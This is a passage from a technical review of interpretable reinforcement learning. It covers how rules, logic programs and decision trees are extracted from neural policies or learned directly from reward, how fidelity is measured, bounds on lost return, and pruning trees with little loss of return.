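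The programs from the other networks varied much more, and ten of the fifteen did worse than a network that samples actions from its probabilities. Editing improved ten programs and left five unchanged, and none needed more than two edits. After editing, all fifteen always reached the goal. Fourteen achieved the best possible return and one fell just short at 0.8108, although according to the abstract every program was optimal.

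After editing, the programs from networks whose training was stopped early matched the network's most probable action only about 71% of the time in the states it visited. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful copy, and separately derives a certificate for the difference in return.

A follow-up used Anthropic's Claude to suggest the edits. Claude read three of the weaker programs and found that the clause for walking to the key had an unnecessary condition about the door, so an agent without the key could get stuck beside the door. Claude wrote four new clauses, and the exact test accepted all of them. The three programs reached the best possible return after one, one and two edits, while the automatic search had needed 65, 98 and 57 trials to repair them. Three programs are a small sample, but the result suggests that the clauses were readable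 enough for Claude to find the fault.

The exact test limits the method to small problems with known rules. Standard planning methods can calculate the best policy for such problems without a network or extraction. For larger problems, Garrido-Merchán replaces the complete list of states with states collected by DAgger and estimates the return from test episodes. An edit could then pass the test by chance, so the guarantee of steady improvement no longer holds.

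### Getting objects from pixels

NUDGE and the Prolog method both start from a state in which the objects are already known. Grandien and colleagues built a system that starts from the screen. It follows a design called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which passes all information through readable descriptions of objects and relations:

1. **Find objects.** A neural network learns to reconstruct the screen from a background and a set of separate objects. It learns without labels, and uses movement between frames to locate the objects more accurately.
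2. **Classify and track them.** A clustering algorithm groups objects that look alike, and a tracker links each object to its position in the previous frame.
3. **Compute relations.** Fixed formulas turn the positions into numbers such as distances and speeds.
4. **Train a policy.** A neural network learns to play the game from these numbers.
5. **Extract rules.** An algorithm called ECLAIRE replaces the neural policy with if-then rules.

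The extracted rules use relations but are still propositional, with conditions such as "the distance between the ball and the paddle is above 12". Each object has a fixed place in the input list. If the screen shows more objects of one type than the list has room for, the system discards the extras.

Errors can enter when the system finds the objects and again when it extracts the rules. Grandien and colleagues tested both steps in Pong, where the maximum score is 21, and in Boxing, where it is 100. For each game, the table gives the setup whose rules scored highest with detected objects:

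| Policy and source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, exact objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, exact objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, most of the loss comes from detection, which lowers the network's score by 28 points. Extracting the rules lowers it by another 13, compared with only 2 when the objects are exact. In Pong, both steps lower the score only slightly, but this depends on the setup. With a larger set of relations, the rules for detected objects averaged −7.6, while the network they came from scored 16.8. Each of these averages covers only five episodes.

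The researchers also tried to detect objects in a skiing game, where the system often mistook trees for the player. They didn't train a policy on that game. They consider the extracted rules hard to interpret because there are many, their conditions are long, and rules that recommend different actions can apply at the same time.

### Inventing predicates from recorded play

Even with perfect object detection, a human designer still has to choose the predicates used in the rules. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) instead builds predicates from a trained agent's recorded play. It starts with only distance, direction and a test for whether an object is absent. For the game GetOut, it divides distance into 100 narrow ranges and direction into 90. Each range gives a candidate predicate for a pair of objects, such as "the distance between the enemy and the player is from 0.04 to 0.05".

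The method uses two scores to select useful candidates for an action. Necessity is how often the predicate holds in states where the teacher took the action. Sufficiency is how often it doesn't hold in states where the teacher did something else. A predicate with a very narrow range rarely holds, so it usually has high sufficiency and low necessity. Joining every range produces a predicate that always holds, which has high necessity and low sufficiency. The method therefore joins ranges for the same objects and then removes the least helpful ones until sufficiency is high enough.

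One invented predicate for GetOut is true when the enemy is between 0.04 and 0.08 away. Sha and colleagues interpret this as a safe distance for jumping over it, and the method uses the predicate in rules for jumping. The method then learns the weights of the rules from reward, as NUDGE does.

They compared the method with a version of NUDGE that had no predicates designed for the task:

| Game | Random play | Neural agent | NUDGE without task predicates | Invented predicates | Human |
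|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | −22.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 3Fishes | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Without its usual hand-written predicates, NUDGE does no better than random play in GetOut and Loot, and barely better in 3Fishes, so much of its success evidently depends on them. Invented predicates recover most of the lost performance but make the policy longer, with 27 rules in GetOut and 101 in Loot. Many of the conditions in these rules are ranges of angles that a reader has to interpret.

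This method still receives exact object positions. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also works with images. It trains a classifier for each new predicate on features from DINOv3, a vision network already trained on other images. The training penalizes a predicate if its value changes after an action that shouldn't affect it, or doesn't change after one that should.

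### Learning what a predicate means

A relation such as "left of" can also need a different test in each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any height. In Skiing, the test depends on the player's position relative to the midpoint between the next two flags.

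Their system learns these tests from reward, without a trained policy as a teacher. A language model first writes a generic test for each predicate. A small neural network then learns its own test, which takes the relative position of two objects and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. Training rewards success in the game and penalizes differences from the generic test. This penalty can shrink over time, letting the network adapt the predicate to the game.

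In a simplified version of Kangaroo without enemies, the agent scored 3,683 points with tests written by experts and 3,625 with the best learned tests. It scored only 910 with Claude's generic tests unchanged, and 1,280 when it learned from reward alone, without the generic tests as a guide. The learned tests were less successful in the full game, where the agent reached its main goal 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times with the expert tests.

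People or other programs still supply the list of predicates, the rules and the object positions. Learning the tests can also change what a predicate means without changing its name. In some runs, "left of ladder" also held near an unrelated ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Anyone who takes these names literally will misjudge when a rule that uses them applies.

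## How do relational systems learn readable rules without a trained network?

In relational reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy directly from reward, without a trained network to imitate. It receives its state as objects and relations, and learns a policy expressed in the same terms. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) combined Q-learning, a standard way of estimating Q-values by trial and error, with trees whose tests are written in first-order logic.

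The test problem was the blocks world, where blocks stand on the floor or on each other and the agent moves one uncovered block at a time. The state is a list of facts, such as on(b, a) for "b stands on a" and clear(b) for "nothing stands on b". Typical goals are to put every block on the floor, build a single stack, or put one particular block on another.

### Q-learning with a logical tree

After each step, Q-learning revises its estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The simplest version keeps a table with a row for every state. Four named blocks can stand in 73 arrangements, but ten can stand in almost 59 million, and a table filled in for four blocks contains nothing about a fifth. Džeroski and colleagues replaced the table with a tree:

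1. Play an episode and record each state, action and reward.
2. Compute a Q-value for each recorded step.
3. Store the facts of the state, the goal, the action and the Q-value as one example.
4. Fit a regression tree, which has numbers in its leaves, to all the examples so far. Its tests can contain variables.
5. Choose actions with the new tree in the next episode, and repeat.

Suppose the goal is to put every block on the floor, the agent earns 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9. A good last move is then worth 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. A tree learned on up to four blocks might begin like this:

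```
Does the action move a block X from another block to the floor?
  yes:  Does a second block Y stand on a block?
          no:   1.00
          yes:  Does a third block Z stand on a block?
                  no:   0.90
                  yes:  0.81
  no:   ...
```

No test names a particular block, so the tree also gives a value for a tower of ten. That value is 0.81, but the true one is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, because eight more moves have to follow. The agent only needs to rank its actions, so a wrong value does harm only if it changes the ranking. For example, if the tree put all the useless moves into one leaf with a value of 0.83, they would outrank the good move whenever three or more blocks still stood on others. Training on four blocks would never reveal this error, because the only way for three of the four to stand on others is a single tower, which allows just one move.

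Džeroski and colleagues therefore added a second stage. The Q-tree marks which actions are best in each recorded state, and the learner fits another tree that only separates the best actions from the rest. For this goal, one rule is enough:

```
move(X, floor)  :-  clear(X), on(X, Y), block(Y)
```

To apply the rule to a ten-block tower, the agent tries each block in place of X. Only the top block is clear, and it stands on another block, so the agent moves it to the floor. That uncovers the next block, which now satisfies the same conditions. After nine moves, no block satisfies them, and the task is finished.

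The derived policy is the part worth reading, because the Q-tree mixes the choice of action with the distance to the goal. The Q-tree therefore keeps growing as the problem gets larger, while the policy rule stays the same. Deriving the policy tree from the Q-tree is also a kind of distillation, although the teacher is itself made of logical tests.

Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, say that this early work produces readable policies that carry over to new problems but becomes ineffective on more complex tasks. Its search for tests also can't use gradients, the method behind most progress in deep learning. In 2007, Gretton took an intermediate step by writing out a set of possible policies in advance and training a weight for each by gradient. According to Jiang and Luo, this required an expert to specify suitable rules for every task.

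### Rules with trainable weights

Jiang and Luo moved the weights from whole policies to single rules. They adapted differentiable inductive logic programming, a method that Evans and Grefenstette had developed for learning rules from labelled examples. It gives every fact a truth value between 0 and 1 so that gradient methods can train the rules' weights. The resulting system, called NLRL, works as follows:

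1. **Write out candidates.** A template states how many variables a rule's conclusion has, how many extra variables its conditions may introduce, and whether they may use invented predicates. The program generates every rule with two conditions that fits.
2. **Weight them.** The candidates for one rule share a total weight of 1.
3. **Reason softly.** Each candidate contributes its conclusion in proportion to its weight. If two rules support the same fact with values a and b, the fact gets a + b − ab, so 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8. Several rounds of this let one rule use another's conclusions.
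4. **Act and update.** The truth values of the possible actions become probabilities, and a policy-gradient method with a neural critic updates the weights, as in NUDGE.

How NLRL converts truth values to probabilities affects how readable its policies are. Take a tower of four blocks with d on top, and suppose the rule "move X to the floor if X is on top" has a weight of 0.6, while the other candidate rules derive nothing in this state. The only supported action, move(d, floor), then has a truth value of 0.6. NLRL spreads the missing 0.4 evenly over all 25 possible actions, so this action gets a probability of 0.616. Rescaling the truth values to add up to 1 would instead give it a probability of 1, and training would then do little to raise the weight further. Jiang and Luo found that such rescaling led to convoluted policies.

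For the task of stacking four scattered blocks, NLRL learned these rules, with their weights in front:

```
0.964  pred1(X, Y)  :-  on(X, Z), top(Y)
0.970  pred2(X)     :-  on(X, Y), isFloor(Y)
0.960  pred3(X)     :-  on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X)
0.923  pred4(X, Y)  :-  pred2(X), pred1(Y, X)
0.903  move(X, Y)   :-  pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y)
```

The system invented the four numbered predicates, so a reader has to work out what they mean. Predicate 3 is true of a block on top of a stack at least two blocks high, and predicate 4 is true of an uncovered block on the floor. The last rule therefore moves an uncovered block from the floor onto an existing stack. This rule doesn't apply at the start, when every block is on the floor, so the agent moves at random until it happens to create a stack.

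Jiang and Luo trained each agent from a single starting position and then changed the problem without retraining. Each step costs 0.02, finishing earns 1, and an agent that never finishes gets about −0.98. In cliff-walking, the agent has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff along the bottom edge, which costs 1. In the windy version, it has a 10% chance of drifting downwards at each step. These are average returns:

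| Task | NLRL | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack 4 blocks (training) | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstack 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack 4 blocks (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Stack 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Put a on b, 4 blocks (training) | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Put a on b, 7 blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff, 5-by-5 grid (training) | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
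| Cliff, 7-by-7 grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff, 5-by-5 grid (training) | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff, new start at top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Windy cliff, 7-by-7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The rules perform almost as well when the number of blocks grows, while the network fails completely. Part of that failure comes from narrow training. The network's inputs for the fifth, sixth and seventh blocks were always zero in training, and on the grid without wind, its training covered little beyond one route. When it trained with wind, which pushed it into other cells, it beat the rules from all three new starting points on the same grid but still failed on larger grids.

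The cliff-walking rules also let a reader find a fault. One rule moves the agent right whenever it is above the bottom row, and another moves it down in the rightmost column. In that column, both apply with nearly equal strength, so the agent bumps into the wall about half the time. This wastes about one step per episode on average, which accounts for the gap between 0.862 and 0.880. The rule for moving left requires a number to be its own successor, which is impossible, so the agent has in effect learned not to go left.

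### Why the candidates multiply

NLRL assigns a weight to every candidate rule. With m possible conditions and two conditions per rule, there are m(m − 1)/2 candidates. In the blocks world, the predicates on, top, isFloor and one for the goal combine with the variables X, Y and Z to form 24 possible conditions, which gives 276 pairs. Rules with three conditions would raise the number to 2,024. Invented predicates let NLRL build longer conditions out of pairs, but each invented predicate adds more possible conditions and has a meaning that is harder to follow.

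In *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra and De Raedt (2023) found that NLRL took about ten times as long per episode as their own system, DERRL, and failed to converge on two of their five tasks. NUDGE limits the growth in candidate rules, but it needs a pretrained teacher network to select them.

### DERRL

DERRL gives a weight to each possible condition instead of each possible rule. For the 24 conditions in the example, Hazra and De Raedt's formula gives 48 trainable parameters. A small neural network produces the rules:

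1. For each action, the network outputs the probability that each condition belongs in the rule.
2. DERRL draws a rule from these probabilities.
3. It tries every assignment of different objects to the rule's variables and scores how well the conditions hold in the current state.
4. The scores of all the actions become probabilities, the agent acts, and a policy-gradient method updates the network.

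The network receives only the index of the action, not the state. After training, it outputs a fixed rule for each action, so nobody has to interpret the network.

The score of a rule with n conditions is the sum of the probabilities of the conditions that hold, minus n − 1, with a minimum of zero. With two conditions at 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 if both hold and 0 if either fails. If two actions have scores of 0.5 and 0, a softmax gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. Even an action with the maximum score of 1 gets only 73% when the other scores 0, so the policy used to explore during training is much more random than the final rules.

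Users can also rule out pointless combinations of conditions, such as X being on Y while Y is on X. DERRL then adds a penalty equal to the product of the two conditions' probabilities, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a penalty of 0.56. Without such constraints, learning was slower and the rules contained redundant conditions.

To put one particular block on another, DERRL learned two rules:

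```
move(X, Y)  :-  top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y)
move(X, Y)  :-  top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X, Y)
```

The first rule clears blocks away, and the second makes the final move. Hazra and De Raedt explain that the first applies while one of the two goal blocks is covered. But its conditions don't mention the goal, and they can also hold when both blocks are free. A reader then needs the weights or an order of priority to know which rule takes precedence.

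The rules transfer well. These are some of the average returns, where a graph network is a neural network designed for data about objects and their connections:

| Task | DERRL | NLRL | Graph network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world (training) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| More blocks | 0.92 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| New pair of goal blocks | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
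| Keys and doors (training) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| More keys and doors | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic game, new starting numbers | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

On two of the three training tasks behind these rows, the plain network matches or slightly beats DERRL, and on the third, keys and doors, it is clearly ahead. DERRL does better when the problem changes. The low NLRL scores need some caution, since Jiang and Luo's own NLRL agent stayed close to the best possible return with up to seven blocks. Hazra and De Raedt trained NLRL on three blocks, and their version never learned to check that the target block was uncovered.

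DERRL's smaller search limits what its rules can express. Unlike NLRL, it can't invent predicates or learn recursive rules. The user also has to set the maximum number of rules per action.

### Neural DNF-MT

In *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025), the policy itself is a neural network during training, but one built so that it can turn into a logic program. The first layer combines inputs with "and", and the second combines the results with "or". Each node computes

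output = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|)

where each input xᵢ runs from −1 for false to 1 for true. Take two inputs with weights of 6. With δ = 1, β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh turns that into almost exactly 1. If one is false, the sum is −6 and the output is almost −1, so the node behaves like "and". With δ = −1, β is +6, and one true input is enough, which makes the node an "or". Training starts with a δ of 0.1 in size and raises it gradually to 1, because the network may learn nothing if the logical behaviour is at full strength from the beginning.

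Baugh and colleagues usually train this network on reward, with an ordinary neural critic and no rule templates. They then remove connections that make no difference and change every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, which lets them read each node as a rule. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the result is an ordinary logic program. If the best policy is random, they keep the second layer's weights and produce a program with probabilities. In a corridor where the agent sees only the walls beside it, one such program moves the agent right with probability 0.959 if the only wall is on the left, and left with probability 0.581 if there are no walls.

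These published programs are propositional, meaning they have no variables for objects, unlike those of NLRL and DERRL. The probabilistic form can also be long, because it needs a separate line for each possible combination of first-layer outputs, which is up to 1,024 lines for ten nodes.

Rounding the weights can change the policy. In one failed run, the "or" node for an action had three inputs:

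| Input to the node | Value before rounding | Weight before rounding | Value after rounding | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c7 | −0.51 | 1.29 | −1 | 6 |
| c9 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1 | 6 |
| c11 | −0.78 | 4.33 | −1 | 6 |

Before rounding, the one true input has so little weight that the node outputs −0.86, which means false. Rounding makes the weights equal, so one true input is enough to make the node true. Another action is already true in the same state, so the program recommends two actions at once.

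Rounding trained networks into readable programs sometimes made them perform worse. In a task that involved opening three doors along a corridor, 3 of 16 trained networks output several actions or none after rounding, while the other 13 produced programs that finished in the fewest possible steps. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% for the network to 40.8% for the program, and the program differed from a standard strategy table in 27.9% of states, compared with 20.7% for the network. In a taxi game, Baugh and colleagues couldn't get the network to learn from reward, so they distilled it from an ordinary trained network instead. After rounding, the taxi failed to finish in time from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states.

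When rounding works, the program is easy to edit. Baugh and colleagues changed the corridor task so that the agent had to operate the goal square instead of walking onto it. They edited one rule, added another, and converted the program back into a network, which solved the new task without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor couldn't complete the new task.

### Mixing rules with a neural policy

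NLRL, DERRL and neural DNF-MT are hard to use in a fast video game, where an agent must dodge as well as plan. BlendRL, a 2025 system by Shindo, Delfosse and others, has two policies that run side by side. A neural policy receives the pixels, and weighted logical rules receive the objects. The probability of each action is

π = β π_neural + (1 − β) π_logic

where β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. In Kangaroo, readable rules give control to the neural policy if a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logical policy if nothing is nearby.

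GRAIL builds on this design but replaces BlendRL's handwritten predicate tests with learned ones. The agent can't learn which rules are useful until their predicates mean something, but the predicates receive a learning signal only through the rules. Shindo and colleagues therefore train the predicates first, with the enemies removed, the neural policy switched off, the rule weights fixed, and rewards only for the game's main goals. Then they freeze the predicates, bring back the enemies, and train the neural policy and the blending from scratch.

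During the first stage in Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals as its tests moved away from the language model's generic ones, so the generic tests served mainly as a starting point. In the simplified version of Seaquest, GRAIL scored 981 with Claude's tests as a guide, while BlendRL scored 983 with expert tests and 559 with Claude's tests unchanged.

The results in the full games are less clear. In Seaquest, BlendRL with expert tests had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed the main goal of rescuing all six divers. GRAIL, guided by GPT-4o's tests, completed that goal 1.05 times per episode. In Kangaroo, BlendRL reached the main goal more often, but GRAIL with Claude's tests had the highest return, 8,155.

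### What remains unreadable

The least readable part of a BlendRL or GRAIL agent is the neural policy, which mostly takes over when enemies are close. The blending rules show when the neural policy is in control, but not whether it will jump or duck. A single action may also come partly from both policies, because training includes a bonus that is largest when β is one half, to keep the agent from relying on only one. In Skiing, however, the blending program always chooses the logical policy.

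GRAIL's predicate networks are less of a problem because each has only two inputs, the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, so a person can draw its complete behaviour as a map of the screen. The critics are also opaque, but they are used only during training.

Shindo and colleagues give the example rule "go right if the agent is left of a ladder". To apply it, a reader has to check the learned map for "left of", because its meaning can differ from the usual one.

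Neural DNF-MT has a similar problem when its input is a picture. In the corridor task, an extra neural layer turns the agent's view into true-or-false features, and the extracted program refers to them by number. Baugh and colleagues then search for the smallest set of raw observations that defines each feature. In one program, the agent moves forward whenever it can see the top right corner of its view. That definition fits this corridor but has little to do with whether the way ahead is clear.

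### Who supplies the concepts?

The main objection to relational reinforcement learning, raised by Coppens and colleagues, is that it depends on concepts chosen by a designer. The designer may also have to anticipate which concepts the logic can't define and supply them. Jiang and Luo call their background knowledge minimal, but they have to supply top(X) as well as on(X, Y), because their language has no "not" and so can't state that nothing is on X. Designers often gave early systems a predicate that counted the blocks. For the task with keys and doors, Hazra and De Raedt provide a predicate for matching colours. They also provide ready-made actions such as "go to this object", so the agent doesn't have to learn to navigate.

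NLRL invents new predicates from those it already has, and neural DNF-MT can learn them from raw observations. Both reduce the designer's work, but the new predicates have no names, so someone has to work out what they mean before the rules are of much use. Supplied concepts have familiar names but may not suit the task.

GRAIL partly answers the objection by learning what each supplied predicate name means, so an expert no longer has to write a separate test for each relation in every game. But the list of predicates is still fixed before training, and a language model writes the rules that use them, so the agent doesn't learn which relations matter or how to combine them.

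The learned meanings are also limited to relative position. Training can't turn "close by" into "moving towards the player", because the predicate's network doesn't receive speed as an input. Shindo and colleagues say that non-spatial concepts would need richer inputs. They also warn that a badly wrong generic test could mislead early learning, though they haven't tested this systematically. GRAIL removes much of the work of defining spatial relations, but the designer or the language model still has to choose the vocabulary.

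## How closely do extracted rules match the network?

Researchers usually report how closely extracted rules match the network as a single percentage, called fidelity, which depends heavily on which states they count. Fidelity doesn't apply to agents that learn their rules directly from reward, because they have no network to match.

### Fidelity on which states?

Extracted rules are usually tested on states sampled from the network's own runs. Garrido-Merchán cloned lunar-landing networks into rule lists, using from 2 to 12 intervals per feature. Lists with more intervals matched the network on more of its states, but the lists crashed the lander at every setting, with returns between −467 and −240. Their mistakes led to states that the test set didn't contain. Lists trained with DAgger did far better, although they never matched the network on much more than 78% of states. On cart-pole,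 a list of nine rules matched the network on about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210, while the network scored 490.

Testing on states from the student's runs exposes such mistakes. But each student is then tested on different states, so two students' percentages aren't directly comparable. All students can be tested on the same random states instead, but many of those states may never occur in practice, as with the random inputs that Wang and colleagues used for their simulated creatures.

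High fidelity is also easy to achieve when the network mostly repeats one action. If it jumps in 85% of the test states, the single rule "always jump" has a fidelity of 85%. *ReShap* (2026), which fits simple models to Atari agents, gives no logistic regression result for two of them because each agent's recorded runs contain only one distinct action. A constant rule would match those runs perfectly. Fidelity is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the network takes its most common action.

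The student with the higher fidelity does not always perform better. In a key-and-door task on an 8-by-8 grid, Garrido-Merchán's logic programs agreed with the network on 90.7% of held-out states, while decision trees that used similar relational features agreed on about 98.7%. But on a 16-by-16 grid that none of them had trained on, the programs had a slightly higher average return, at 0.99 compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the trees.

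Fidelity also measures agreement one decision at a time, so it misses the rapid switching between left and right in the pole-balancing tree that Al-Tamari and Kadour extracted. On identical recorded states, the tree's forces stayed close to the network's.

### From disagreement to lost return

An exact formula connects disagreements to the return. Write T for the teacher, taken here as the network's most probable action in each state, and S for the student. The derivation is the one behind VIPER's loss with the two policies swapped, so the teacher acts first and the student finishes the episode. Each extra step for the teacher changes the expected return from that point on from V_S(s) to Q_S(s, T(s)). The change is A_S(s, T(s)), the advantage of the teacher's action when the student acts afterwards. Adding up the changes, with the usual discounting, gives

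J(T) − J(S) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) A_S(s, T(s))

Here J is the expected return, and d(s) is the share of time that the teacher spends in state s, with later steps counting for less:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the teacher is in s at step t)

Sham Kakade and John Langford published this performance-difference identity in 2002.

States where the policies agree add nothing to the sum, because the advantage of a policy's own action is zero. The sum directly includes only disagreements on the teacher's path. The student's mistakes elsewhere still matter, because they lower the student's values V_S and Q_S.

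In the grid without mud, with γ = 0.99 and a start at x = 14, y = 14, the teacher goes up and then right. One student copies the teacher except in the cell beside the goal, where it moves left. It never reaches the goal, so its return is −100. The teacher reaches that cell after nine steps, so the cell's weight d is 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009. Moving right from there gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, whereas the student's value there is −100, so the advantage of moving right is 99. The loss is therefore 100 × 0.009 × 99, or about 90. Subtracting the student's return from the teacher's return of −9.6 also gives about 90.

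A second student goes right first and then up. It disagrees with the teacher in the first five cells of the teacher's path, but going up is just as good as going right in each of them, so every advantage is zero and the student loses nothing.

Someone who knows only how often the policies disagree has to assume the worst about each disagreement. If every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, every return lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), and no advantage can exceed 2Rmax/(1 − γ). Let ε be the total weight d(s) of the states where the policies disagree. Then

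J(T) − J(S) ≤ 2 · Rmax · ε / (1 − γ)²

With Rmax = 1, γ = 0.99 and 1% disagreement, the bound is 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so any two policies differ by at most 200, and the bound is uninformative for a student with 99% fidelity. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require a disagreement rate of at most 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much, because the student that gets stuck beside the goal loses 90, about half its bound of 183. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, no bound based only on the disagreement rate can avoid the squared term.

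The bound also compares the student with a network that always takes its most probable action. If the real network samples its actions from its probabilities, its return may be higher or lower, and the difference has to be added separately.

### Pricing each disagreement

Garrido-Merchán gets a much tighter bound by using the actual advantage in each state where the policies disagree, in place of the largest advantage possible. This advantage-gap certificate is

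|J(T) − J(S)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) |A_S(s, T(s))|

where the sum covers only the states where the policies disagree. Computing it takes four steps:

1. List every state that any policy could reach.
2. Solve a system of linear equations, one per state, for the student's values.
3. Solve a second system for the share of time that the teacher spends in each state.
4. In each state where the policies disagree, compute the advantage of the teacher's action, and add up the weighted sizes.

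The main test used the two-room grid from the Prolog experiments. These are averages over the middle half of fifteen networks:

| Program | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Certificate | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fully trained networks | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| From networks stopped early | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| The same after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

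The worst-case bound is useless here because no two policies in this task can differ by more than 198. For the fully trained networks, the certificate is tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. It equals the true gap because the teacher's action was never better than the program's where they disagreed. The advantages therefore all have the same sign or are zero, so taking their absolute values doesn't change the size of the sum. In the second row, some disagreements helped and others hurt, so their effects partly cancel in the true gap but not in the certificate.

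The average gap favours the program in every row. Garrido-Merchán also gives a one-sided version that counts only the disagreements where the teacher's action was better. This version is zero for the programs from fully trained networks, so they lose nothing by disagreeing with the teacher 5% of the time.

The certificate needs a finite environment with known rules. In other environments, researchers have to estimate the returns from test runs. The calculations that produce the certificate also give the exact returns of both policies, so the difference can be found by subtraction alone. The certificate also shows where the difference comes from, because each of its terms belongs to one state. That could help an engineer decide which extracted rule to repair first.

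### Ten networks and their trees

Ringer and Tokic did this for ten standard control tasks. They extracted a tree with at most 1,024 leaves from each network and ran both policies. The numbers after ± show how much the returns varied:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Mountain car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
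| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Lunar lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees come close to the networks on most of the simpler tasks, but the half-cheetah tree earns only 56% of its network's return and the walker tree 46%. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves are too few for these robots. That fits an earlier result from Bastani and colleagues, whose half-cheetah tree scored 4,014 to its network's 4,189. Their tree had 9,757 nodes, nearly five times as many as a tree with 1,024 leaves. But their network was much weaker than Ringer and Tokic's and may have been easier to copy.

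Averages can also hide unreliable trees. The pendulum tree's return is only slightly lower than the network's, but it varies twice as much.

On the lunar lander with a fixed set of actions, the tree scores 84 points higher than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted, but they didn't test this. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) offers other possible reasons for a similar result. The teacher there hadn't finished learning and still chose partly at random, so it sometimes picked a worse action when several had similar probabilities, while the students always took the same action in a given state. The training data also contained only states in which some power line was heavily loaded, so the students didn't use their limited size on states where the choice of action mattered little. Finally, the settings of the grid's switches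 may be a better guide to the right action than the line loads the network relied on, and trees handle such discrete variables well.

None of these returns measures fidelity. The swimmer's tree and network both average 355, but they could be using different strokes.

### What pruning does to the return

Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Two of their methods look only at the tree and its training data. One cuts off everything below a certain depth, and the other stops splitting once most of the examples at a node have the same action. The third method also uses the tree's behaviour:

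1. Run the tree and count how often it passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. If the return has fallen too far, restore the nodes and try again with half the batch.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, then start again.

The test in step 4 is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. A lander may rarely need a particular correction but crash without it. This third method worked best in most of the tasks.

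In general, the return falls slowly as the tree shrinks and then drops sharply. On the lunar lander with continuous actions, however, it recovered after a long decline:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves does better than the tree with 126, and its returns vary less. Small differences between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance, since returns vary by 90 points or more around each average. Pruning also temporarily raised the return on Acrobot, possibly because it removed branches that had overfitted.

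The pruning method checks only the return, so it can change the tree's decisions as long as the tree keeps performing well. A pruned tree is therefore a better candidate for controlling the system than for explaining the network. Ringer and Tokic don't report how often the pruned trees agree with the networks they came from.

### What can be proved about a tree

A proof can rule out rare failures that test runs might miss. Decision trees make proofs easier because each leaf assigns one action to a simple region of states defined by a few thresholds. If the environment also follows simple equations, a computer can treat the whole system as a finite list of cases.

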